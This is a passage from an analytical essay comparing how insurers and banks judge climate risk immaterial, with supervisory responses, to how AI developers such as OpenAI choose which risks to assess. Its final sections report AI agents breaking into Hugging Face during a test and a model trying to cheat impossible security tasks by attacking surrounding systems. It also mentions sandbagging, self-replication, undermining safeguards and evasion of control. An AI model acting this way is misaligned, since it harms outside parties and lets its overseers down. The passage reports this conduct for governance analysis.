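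That equals growth of 2.8% to 3.7% a year. The invented insurer's thirty-year finding changed from immaterial to material at 2.7%, so on the French figures its extra net claims would be material, at €26m to €40m. The comparison is rough, because a stress test describes a severe future. If the French figures include ordinary inflation, which the invented example leaves out, the lower rate would also fall below 2.7%. French insurers also have less freedom than most to raise prices, because the law limits catastrophe premiums.

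Insurers can also reprice only as fast as claims data arrive. After heavy rain in the summer of 2021, BaFin surveyed 176 insurers and reinsurers with exposure to natural catastrophes, and their answers showed that losses from that event had risen further. An insurer that sets next year's premiums from this year's claims may start with a figure that is too low.

Reinsurance is also a reasonable ground, under certain conditions. The Central Bank wants insurers to test whether affordable reinsurance will remain available, a concern EIOPA also raised. Its point about indirect effects goes further, because an insurer with a valid, well-priced contract can still go unpaid if its reinsurer fails. The invented insurer's reinsurers pay €40m of its claims in an average year. If one reinsurer provided all of that cover and failed, the insurer would lose that amount, which is well over its threshold,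 even if its customers' claims stayed the same. Insurers usually reduce this risk by spreading their cover over several reinsurers, but a year of bad storms around the world would hurt all the reinsurers at once.

Insurers can also underestimate their risk by relying on the legal capital requirement. In June 2024 the Central Bank of Ireland observed that insurers with Irish flood risk had failed to note that the standard formula's natural catastrophe calculation left out Irish floods, according to A&L Goodbody. An Irish property insurer using the formula could therefore have had a large flood exposure and no capital requirement specifically for it. Insurers could have noticed this gap without any view about the future climate. EIOPA has proposed adding Irish floods to the calculation.

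Many Irish insurers belong to international groups, and in 2021 the Central Bank found that many of them placed a blanket reliance on the group for help after a shock. Some also use the group's climate analysis, which the Central Bank allows if they adapt it to the Irish business. A group's finding that climate risk is immaterial is a poor substitute for the insurer's own assessment. Suppose the invented insurer belonged to a group with own funds of €20bn. Its combined loss of €34.2m would be less than 0.2% of the group's own funds, so the group could correctly call the loss immaterial, but it would be 6.8% of the subsidiary's own funds. The group might rescue the subsidiary, but it usually has no obligation to.

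Small size and missing data are sound reasons for doing simpler work, but they are not evidence that the risk is small. The Central Bank accepts simplified or qualitative methods at first and expects firms to improve them over time. Its guidance applies even to captives (insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks), and every firm has to assess materiality, though small and less complex firms may not need further scenarios.

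### Does the supervisor reject the conclusion or the paperwork?

On paper, the Central Bank asks for more than EIOPA does. EIOPA expects insurers to explain a finding that climate risk is immaterial, while the Central Bank wants them to justify it with "sufficient evidence". An explanation can be coherent and still wrong, and a supervisor has some chance of noticing the error if it has evidence such as a map of insured buildings or the terms of the reinsurance.

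The Central Bank's public criticism has concerned how insurers reach and record their conclusions. It has asked for better-explained baselines, wider coverage of risks and more internal challenge. Neither William Fry nor Arthur Cox mentions an insurer in the 2024 review that had to reverse its conclusion. Some may have done so privately, since the Central Bank gave individual firms direct feedback after its 2021 review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the Central Bank rejects a conclusion on substance.

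It is sensible for supervisors to concentrate on an insurer's reasoning first. If a supervisor simply told an insurer that its climate risk was material, it would be replacing the board's judgement with its own, and the board might then stop thinking about the question. But a careful document can support a poor conclusion, and a supervisor who has only that document will find the conclusion hard to dispute.

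The French stress test gives the ACPR a stronger position because the supervisor can compare the results with each insurer's own estimate of its risk in the ORSA. The test found significant exposure to climate shocks in both the short and long term, and the ACPR showed each insurer its own results in a private meeting. An insurer whose ORSA treated the risk as immaterial would have had to explain the difference.

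Since 2022, EU rules have also required insurers to consider sustainability risks, which include climate risk, in their underwriting and reserving policies and in the opinion of the actuarial function, the internal team that checks the insurer's technical calculations. An actuary who sees storm claims rising could therefore raise the matter even if the insurer had dismissed it in the ORSA. But the actuary would have to be willing to contradict colleagues, and in a small firm the same people may have worked on both the ORSA and the actuarial opinion.

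Germany has asked less of insurers with a low risk profile. Koch, who works in risk management at a German reinsurer, reported BaFin's position that these firms need not run long-term climate scenarios, and need not give reasons in the ORSA if climate risk is immaterial. If it is material, they must at least state how far they are exposed to it. The exemption saves work for firms that mostly face little risk, but a firm with a low overall risk profile can still have material climate risk. Without written reasons, a supervisor also cannot tell from the ORSA report whether the firm considered climate risk at all. BaFin could still ask, because it expects every firm it supervises to be able to explain plausibly why climate risks are not material.

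The latest Irish review covered governance. William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter of 2026* (2026) reports that insurers needed to improve their key risk indicators for climate change, which show a board when a risk is growing, and to report on them regularly. For an insurer that has found climate risk immaterial, such an indicator would work like the PRA's triggers and prompt the board to reassess the risk.

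The Central Bank has also surveyed almost all Irish insurers, apart from captives and a few other types, about the coming changes to Solvency II. The answers will help it learn how many intend to apply for small and non-complex status, and so how many could use the directive's exemption from long-term climate scenarios.

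## The European Central Bank and banks that judged climate risk immaterial

Banks must carry out their own version of the ORSA, the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), in which they decide which of their risks are material and how much capital they need to cover them. The main difference is that the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, whereas EIOPA has to work through thirty national authorities. ECB staff read these banks' internal papers, and the ECB can order a bank to redo its work by a fixed date and charge it for each day it is late.

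The comparison with insurers is imperfect. Climate change mostly hurts banks through their loans, for example when a flood reduces the value of a house that secures a mortgage. The ECB also asks about "climate-related and environmental" risks, which include pollution and the loss of biodiversity, so banks have more to assess. And a bank has a stronger motive to play a risk down, because the ECB's annual score affects how much capital the bank must hold.

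### What the ECB found in 2021

In November 2020 the ECB published a guide with 13 expectations about climate and environmental risks. It then asked 112 banks, with combined assets of €24 trillion, to grade themselves against the guide. According to the ECB's *The state of climate and environmental risk management in the banking sector* (2021), the banks rated 90% of their own practices as only partly in line with the expectations or not in line at all. This was easy to admit, since nearly every bank was in the same position and the ECB was going to check, but it suggests that firms can assess themselves fairly honestly when somebody else sets the standard.

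The banks did worse on materiality, where each had to decide for itself what counted as material. About 58% said the risks were material over some period. The ECB put the other 41%, or about 46 banks, into a single category, "not material or no assessment done". It did not say how many of these had assessed the risks and found them immaterial, so 46 is only an upper limit on that number.

The ECB (2021) said that all the banks that reported the risks as immaterial had "significant shortcomings" in their assessments. Some had made too little use of the data they had, or had not found proxies for risks that were hard to measure. Others had looked at physical risk or transition risk but not both, or had left out some of the ways a bank can lose money.

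This is fairly strong evidence that the poor assessments and the reassuring answers were connected. About 60% of all the banks had an assessment without significant shortcomings. If quality had nothing to do with the answer, about 60% of the banks with immateriality findings should have passed too. Even if there were only ten such banks, the chance that all ten would fail is:

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000

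Another possible explanation is that supervisors already believed climate risk was material to every bank, and so assessed the banks that disagreed more harshly. The ECB published too little about individual banks to rule this out. But some of the faults it listed are easy to verify, such as leaving out physical risk altogether, and a bank that does this is more likely to judge climate risk immaterial.

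The ECB criticised these banks' reasons for judging climate risk immaterial but did not estimate what any of them stood to lose, so its finding does not establish that they were wrong.

The review also weakens some insurers' argument that climate risk lies beyond the planning horizon. The ECB asked banks separately about the next three to five years and the period after that. Half of all the banks saw a material risk within three to five years, and only 8% saw one arising solely in the longer term.

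### Checking the loan files

The ECB looked again in 2022, this time at 107 large banks, and reported the results in *Walking the talk* (2022). Of these, 86 said they were materially exposed to climate risk and 21 did not. None of the 21 had fully covered its main types of risk and its main portfolios.

This resembles the 2021 result but is weaker evidence, because the ECB found blind spots in 96% of all the banks, leaving only about four with none. If the two tests were about equally strict, 21 banks picked at random from the 107 would have had a roughly 40% chance of including none of those four, so the actual 21 were not clearly worse than the rest on this measure. Better evidence is that banks with sounder and more complete assessments were more likely to find the risks material, although the ECB did not say by how much.

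Banks' blind spots were often large. For example, a mortgage lender has a major gap if it manages transition risk only for its few corporate clients, however well it does so, because most of its money is in houses, which can flood. Many banks also left gaps in the time periods they covered. Only about a third looked at both the next five years and the period beyond when they assessed the risk of borrowers failing to repay, and only about one in ten did so for risks such as a fall in market prices.

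The ECB found some of these problems by picking several of a bank's largest clients that looked exposed to transition risk, asking for their files and comparing them with what the bank had said it did. Supervisors chose the clients partly with an open-source tool that compares a company's production plans with a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. In one anonymised example, a power company had added coal capacity in 2021 and had no concrete plans for other kinds of capacity until 2025.

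An insurance supervisor could do something similar by picking twenty insured buildings on a flood plain and asking how the insurer had treated them. This is a much better test than reading the ORSA, because the insurer does not choose the evidence. It also takes the supervisor more time, which may be why none of the insurance reviews seems to have tried it.

### From expectations to daily penalties

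After the 2022 review the ECB sent every bank a letter listing its shortcomings, of which there were more than 25 on average. It expected banks to meet all its expectations by the end of 2024 at the latest, and set two earlier milestones:

- by the end of March 2023, a sound and comprehensive materiality assessment;
- by the end of 2023, management of the risks across the bank's strategy, governance and risk management.

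Banks had until the end of 2024 to build the risks into their stress tests and ICAAP, among other work, though the ECB adjusted the dates for some banks. Putting materiality first was sensible, because a bank that misjudges which risks matter will also do the later steps badly.

The ECB then made some of these demands legally binding. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, gave the numbers in *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks* (Elderson, 2025). After the March 2023 deadline, the ECB issued 28 binding decisions, and in 22 of them it warned of periodic penalty payments if the bank failed to comply. After the deadline at the end of 2023, it issued binding decisions to nine more banks.

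A periodic penalty payment is a charge for each day that a bank fails to meet a binding requirement after the deadline. The decision sets out the requirement, the deadline and the warning. The charge accrues until the bank complies, for up to six months, according to the law firm Jones Day's *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* (2026). The ECB then calculates the total, taking into account the severity and length of the breach and the bank's daily turnover. Unlike an ordinary fine for a past breach, a daily charge gives the bank a reason to comply sooner.

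The ECB has announced two of these penalties for climate risk, against the Spanish bank ABANCA (ECB, 2025) and the much larger French bank Crédit Agricole (ECB, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a third.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Full days late | 65 | 75 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
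| Average per day | about €2,900 | about €100,700 |
| Announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |

Crédit Agricole's daily penalty was about 35 times ABANCA's, presumably mostly because its turnover is larger. At these rates, delay makes little financial sense. In about three days, Crédit Agricole's penalty reached roughly the £270,000 that the PRA estimated a large insurer would spend in a year on the PRA's climate proposals. A big bank's assessment would cost more than an insurer's, but probably not enough to make 75 days of penalties worth paying.

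Both banks had advance notice. ABANCA's binding deadline came a year after the date the ECB had set for banks in general, and more than three years after the guide was published. The PRA, by contrast, expects insurers only to be ready, if a supervisor asks, to explain why they judged climate risk immaterial.

### What the penalties punished

The ECB penalised both banks for inadequate assessments rather than for wrong conclusions. It said that ABANCA "did not sufficiently assess and document" the materiality of its risks before the deadline, and that Crédit Agricole did not sufficiently assess the materiality of its risks. It did not say what either bank had concluded, so the cases do not show a supervisor overturning a finding that risks were immaterial.

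They also concerned the quality of the work. The word "sufficiently" implies that a bank could submit a document on time and still be in breach if the ECB judged it inadequate. ABANCA would still have been in breach if it had delivered a thin assessment on 31 March.

The ECB takes the same approach to climate stress tests, according to Mondaq's *ECB Sanctions For Failure To Comply With Climate Stress Tests*. It does not directly penalise a bad result, but it may penalise a bank that ignores the requirements attached to the test or meets them late.

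In principle, then, a bank could do a thorough assessment, find the risks immaterial and have no further obligations, but the ECB had not come across such a bank by the end of 2022. A cautious bank might conclude that it was safer to judge the risks material.

The ECB's choice to punish inadequate assessments rather than wrong conclusions makes enforcement much easier. The ECB only has to show what an assessment is missing, such as a portfolio the bank left out, whereas proving that the risk was material would mean defending a forecast of losses that nobody can make precisely. A regulator of AI developers would face the same choice, and would probably find it even harder to prove that a developer had misjudged a danger that has never occurred.

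The cases show that a supervisor with enough power can make a firm examine a risk properly, but they are not evidence that firms are usually mistaken when they judge climate risk immaterial, or that a supervisor could make them change that judgement.

### The banks' side

Crédit Agricole expressed its "incomprehension" at the penalty, according to an AFP report in Space Daily's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures*. The bank said that the penalty related to only a small part of its work, that it already took climate risk into account in its models, and that giving the ECB the level of detail it wanted had required extensive work. The bank also said that the fine concerned only timing, according to KnowESG's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million in Climate Risk Crackdown*.

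The bank also said that climate risk was "immaterial at the Crédit Agricole group level". It said this publicly just after paying €7.6m over its materiality assessment, which fits the view that the ECB had not penalised the conclusion. The bank may be right about the group as a whole, but a loss that is small for a group can be large for one of its companies, as with the Irish insurers that belong to international groups. This is a good reason for the ECB to insist on detail, and providing that detail may be what took Crédit Agricole so long.

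Banks have a more general legal complaint. The ECB's guide is not binding, but the ECB can write parts of it into a binding decision for an individual bank. Jones Day says such measures are particularly complex to challenge. A bank can ask for an internal review or go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the threshold for success there is high. Lowet made a similar objection to EIOPA's Opinion. The ECB replies that the guide only describes how banks should apply existing law on risk management, which is plausible for the general duty to assess climate risk but less so for every detail of the method.

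The criticism that this kind of enforcement produces mere paperwork is partly right, and the best evidence for it comes from the ECB. In 2022 it found that 55% of banks had practices they had put into effect only partly or not at all. Banks had written policies on climate risk and then declared the relevant clients out of scope, or had ignored the information when they decided whether to lend. The length of the ECB's letters probably didn't help. They listed 25 shortcomings for each of 107 banks, and a bank with a long list is tempted to start with whatever is easiest to document.

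The threat of a daily penalty could make this worse, since a bank being charged €100,000 a day wants to submit something acceptable as fast as it can. The best protection is to compare the policies with real client files, as the ECB did in 2022.

The complaint about burden goes well beyond climate risk. In *Supervision in uncertain times* (Montagner, 2025), Patrick Montagner, a member of the ECB's supervisory board, discusses whether supervision is too strict. Starling Trust, a company that publishes on banking supervision, reports that the ECB has since planned a review of its outstanding demands on banks, starting in October 2026, so that supervisors can "discontinue or simplify" those with little impact. The ECB should keep its demands to fix weak materiality assessments, because so much else depends on those assessments, but it should probably drop many of its demands about the 2,700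 shortcomings.

### Did the assessments improve?

Among the banks in the 2022 review, the share reporting a material exposure rose from 56% in 2021 to 80% in 2022. By July 2025, according to Elderson, the figure was more than 90%. He also said that the assessments were becoming more sophisticated. Many of the banks that had seen no material risk in 2021 evidently changed their minds after looking harder. This is better evidence against their original findings than the ECB's criticism of the quality of their assessments.

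The penalties explain little of this rise. Most of it came between 2021 and 2022, before the first deadline and before the decisions that threatened daily charges. The ECB's questions and its letters to individual banks seem to have been enough for most banks. The threat may have mattered more for those that were slower to act. Elderson described only a few cases in which banks might have missed the deadlines set in the first 28 decisions, so most of the banks that received one seem to have complied in time. The public announcements came too late to affect any of these figures.

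Practices improved too. Elderson reported that 25% of banks had no practices for managing these risks in 2022 and 3% had leading ones. By the end of 2024, 5% had none and 56% had leading ones. These figures make the banks look better than they are, as he acknowledged, because a bank counts as leading even if it applies the practice to only some of its loans. Many banks still did not fully consider mortgages, the same gap the ECB had described in 2022. Elderson was also reporting on the success of his own institution's programme, and no outsider seems to have checked the grades.

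It is harder to tell whether the banks believe their new answers. A bank that has seen the ECB criticise every finding of immateriality may call the risk material simply to avoid an argument. One way to check is to see whether the answer affects the bank's capital planning. All the banks now include climate risk in their stress tests, up from 41% in 2022, but only a third explicitly include it in their capital plans. More than half therefore call the risk material but have not yet explicitly included it in those plans. Some may have good reasons, since a risk can call for a change in lending without calling for more capital, and Elderson noted that banks struggle to quantify some of these risks. Others may have called the risk material without yet acting on that judgement.

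## How AI developers choose which risks to assess

Like insurers, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, must choose which risks to look for before they test a model. Several record their choices in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which severe risks the developer assesses, the thresholds it uses, and what it does when a model reaches one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its criteria for choosing risks, so its framework is a useful example. The framework does not compare OpenAI's process with an insurer's self-assessment, and the comparison here is an inference from how the two kinds of firm work.

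### Five criteria for tracking a risk

Under the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced one from December 2023, OpenAI works in two stages. It first decides which capabilities (things a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software) to track. It then tests new models in the tracked categories and decides whether any has reached a danger threshold. The materiality screen is part of the first stage. OpenAI sets no threshold for a category it does not track, no matter how capable a model is.

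OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible way for the capability to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or to do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
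- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Meta's safety framework partly informed the list. OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. In each category, it sets a High threshold for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical threshold for models that create new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

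A capability that could contribute to severe harm but does not meet the criteria may become a Research Category. OpenAI studies these capabilities and tries to improve its tests, but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. The five Research Categories are acting alone over long periods, underperforming on purpose in tests, surviving and copying itself, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons into this group in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

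Some insurers gave a similar reason in 2019, when they said they lacked the data to model climate risk. OpenAI distinguishes risks it cannot measure from risks that do not matter more clearly than many of those insurers did, and it commits to working on measurement. Even so, it treats a danger that nobody knows how to measure less strictly than one it understands well.

Requiring all five criteria at once also makes the screen strict. Suppose that a capability really does meet them all, and that OpenAI has a 90% chance of judging each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that it tracks the capability is:

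0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The screen would miss a dangerous capability about four times in ten. The real figure could be lower, because the same people judge all five criteria and their errors are probably not independent. But doubt about any one criterion is enough to exclude a risk.

OpenAI's own staff apply the criteria. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the threats, test results and safeguards, and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group, although the company's board can reverse leadership's decisions. Similarly, an insurer's board approves the firm's own account of its risks.

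### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in that category when the company dropped it. In the same revision, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had not affected its decisions.

OpenAI published reasons for handling persuasion risks outside its Preparedness Framework. It says that these risks do not fit the framework's criteria, and it thinks that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, monitors and investigates misuse, including influence operations, and has supported state legislation on showing where AI-generated content comes from. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025)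 that it will handle persuasion risks partly through the Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave.

This is a better explanation than many insurers gave for leaving out climate risk, but OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. The sentence that excludes persuasion refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests that the criterion is severity. It could also be measurability. OpenAI had rated its models for persuasion, but the measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and winning an argument in a study is weak evidence that a model could cause thousands of deaths.

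In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find only one technical explanation for leaving out persuasion, which was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The blogger agreed that there is less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But the blogger argued that persuasion might be impossible to undo, because the people it had worked on would no longer want to undo it. That seems right about a campaign that changed who controls a country's government, but less so about an ordinary misleading advertisement, which opponents can answer.

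The evidence that models can persuade has grown since then. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The result makes harmful persuasion more plausible. It also bears on whether the risk is net new, since a model can talk to far more people than a team of canvassers. But it does not settle whether the harm would be severe in OpenAI's sense, because a larger donation to charity is not a harm. A study from June 2026 also cannot show that OpenAI was wrong in April 2025. It is a good reason to look again, and OpenAI says it reviews its categories when it learns significant new information.

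OpenAI has since returned to the subject under the name "harmful manipulation". In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with new AI laws. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation among the risks it covers, but sets no levels for it and estimates severity and probability only for the other risks. The table compares the two documents.

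| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with thresholds | Covered, with levels |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with thresholds | Covered, with levels |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with thresholds | Covered under loss of control, with levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Covered, but with no levels of their own |
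| Models evading human control | Research only | Covered under loss of control, with levels that OpenAI calls exploratory |
| Persuasion | Left out | Covered as harmful manipulation, with no levels |

OpenAI argues that the best response to many manipulation risks is to monitor how people use a model after release. This makes sense for influence campaigns, which may be visible only as a pattern across many accounts. But monitoring finds harm after it has begun, and OpenAI would still need some idea of how persuasive a model must be for its release to be unwise.

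CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Instructions about behaviour are therefore a weaker safeguard against manipulation than they may appear.

### Out until shown, or in until ruled out

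A developer that is unsure about a risk can leave it out of its assessment until someone shows that it matters, or keep it in until someone rules it out. OpenAI does both, at different stages.

OpenAI starts tracking a capability as a risk category only if it is shown to meet every criterion, so uncertainty about any of them counts against tracking it. Once OpenAI tracks a category, it often reverses the burden of proof. It says in the governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

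OpenAI tightened controls on its model Astra before it had determined whether the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring all agentic use of the model, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have gone without the extra controls for more than three weeks.

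OpenAI takes no such precaution with persuasion. Perhaps nobody can rule out that a current model is dangerously persuasive, but OpenAI has no persuasion threshold, so it does not have to consider whether a model might have crossed one. Similarly, an insurer can use cautious assumptions for every risk on its register without ever asking which risks should be on it.

Developers have good reasons not to keep every risk in their assessments until someone rules it out. No test can prove that a model lacks a capability, so a developer that demanded proof for every imaginable danger would never release anything. Precaution is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors. An insurer saves much less by judging climate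 risk immaterial.

A less demanding option would be to leave some risks out but announce in advance what would bring them back. OpenAI does something similar for models it releases under the governance framework, documenting why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which they may stop being acceptable. It could do the same for persuasion, perhaps by naming a result in a controlled experiment that would make it reconsider. The PRA's "trigger criteria" have the same purpose.

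Even in a tracked category, OpenAI may assess a model only with automated tests. If the results are below levels it has set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. The group can also ask for "deep dives", such as work with human experts or laboratory studies. The automated tests therefore need to be sensitive, as does the rough scenario that the PRA expects from insurers before they decide whether climate risk is material. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it should be wary of results just below the preset levels.

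Anthropic published its reasoning about a close case in its June 2026 system card, the safety report it issues with new models, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can dispute this judgement because they know how close it was, whereas many insurers' solvency reports said only that there were no material climate risks. However, Anthropic both set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it.

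Anthropic has also reduced the consequences it faces if it finds that a model has crossed a risk threshold. In February 2026, it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This removes a protection, but it may also remove a reason to find that a model is safely below a threshold. The ORSA has a similar trade-off because it sets no capital requirement.

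### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, meaning its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, and internal use of its best models. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

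OpenAI had in effect applied a materiality screen to its own research. OpenAI does not say in that post whether anyone was monitoring the test that went wrong, so the screen may not have caused the incident. But the harm came from a test, and OpenAI's list of the riskiest work did not include tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

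The incident also exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires security controls while OpenAI is developing a model rated High, but it requires most other safeguards only before deployment. A model that can break into a company during a test can do harm well before it is deployed.

On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its current Preparedness Framework, and that it would develop the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the company as already rewriting the document. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November it described its safeguards from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it does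 not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

The delay is awkward for OpenAI, which wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached that level under the old text, and OpenAI released it two days after saying so, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had also promised in the 2025 text to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It paused parts of Astra's development and believes that the model's safeguards are sufficient, but it made that judgement itself while saying publicly that the framework needed to change.

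The September guidelines would move OpenAI further towards keeping risks in its assessments until they are ruled out. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI calls this an aspiration. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it has also proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. But a safety case covers only the dangers its writers think of, so someone would still have to decide which ones to include.

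### The insurers' five choices in AI

In the worked example, an insurer could judge climate risk material or immaterial depending on its time horizon, its materiality threshold, and whether it used gross or net losses, focused on averages or extremes, and split its risks. An AI developer makes the same five choices.

OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable acts as a time horizon, because it gives priority to sudden disasters over slow damage. Suppose AI-assisted fraud cost people $30bn a year, or $300bn over ten years. OpenAI's severity criterion of hundreds of billions of dollars has no stated period, so the fraud might count as severe. It would probably still fail the fifth criterion, which requires instantaneous or irremediable harm, because the damage builds gradually and banks and police could respond. This is a sensible way to set priorities if someone else is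 monitoring the slow harms.

OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline for the "net new" criterion is better than most insurers' horizons. If a developer compared each model only with the last one, it could pass a long series of small steps. Five models in a row that each made an attacker 20% more effective would together have a much larger effect:

1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

Each step might look immaterial, but together they would make the attacker two and a half times as effective as at the start. The insurer that raised its prices every year missed the cumulative change in the same way, because it only looked at one year's growth in claims. OpenAI does later allow a moving baseline. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the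 competitor.

A model's danger before and after safeguards is like an insurer's losses before and after reinsurance (gross and net losses). OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, with the best available tools, and then assesses the safeguards separately. This is close to counting losses before reinsurance, as a careful reviewer would want. An insurer that calls climate risk immaterial because of its current reinsurance mixes gross and net risk. OpenAI came close to doing the same with persuasion, when it listed its policies against misuse in the same paragraph as its reason for no longer tracking the risk.

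On averages and extremes, OpenAI's bias runs the opposite way to that of many insurers. Its severity criterion leaves frequent, moderate harm to its ordinary safety work, and its tests try to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. It is harder to measure how often a model misbehaves without any attacker. OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible security tasks, with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, a model that cheated 3% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of a clean record:

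0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

OpenAI ran these tests without its cyber safeguards, so the figures do not reflect normal use. Astra's result is an improvement, but it does not rule out rare failures, and a widely used model has many chances to fail.

A developer can also split a danger into parts that each look small. Suppose a model is just below High in cybersecurity, can work alone for days, and is very good at talking employees into revealing their passwords. It might be a more capable attacker than a model that is slightly above High but lacks the other two abilities. OpenAI recognises some of these combinations. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, and it warns that a model with both strong cyber skills and autonomy could undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. But OpenAI's extra requirements for autonomy apply only if a model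 has already reached High in a tracked category, so they would not cover the model in this example.

OpenAI's two documents also use different thresholds for harm. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1bn of losses, while the Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at "thousands". A model that materially contributed to 500 deaths in a single incident would therefore meet only the first. OpenAI set the higher threshold so that the most severe risks get the attention they deserve, and it says that its other safety work covers smaller harms. It publishes its thresholds before it tests a model, as a reviewer of an insurer would hope, but it can change them between models.

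### Where the comparison breaks down

A finding about an AI model goes out of date much faster than one about the climate. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and about seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical. An insurer's three-year-old view of flood risk may still be roughly right. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year, about as often as an insurer repeats its ORSA, but a risk category it leaves out in April could become dangerous by November. It should time its reviews according to what new models can do, and probably hold one before each major release.

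On the other hand, a developer can test much of the danger now. The property insurer cannot observe its claims in 2055, but OpenAI could ask Astra to break into software. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in a browser component. Astra did well again, and used two previously unknown flaws. A developer with such direct evidence has much less excuse than an insurer for saying that it lacks the data.

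The tests also have limits. Once a model scores 100%, the test can no longer show whether its successor is more dangerous. A model, unlike a river, might also behave differently when it is being measured, which is why OpenAI studies deliberate underperformance. And a capability test covers only part of what determines harm. OpenAI can find out whether Astra can write an attack, but how many people would use one, whom they would target and how much damage they would do are nearly as uncertain as flood claims in thirty years.

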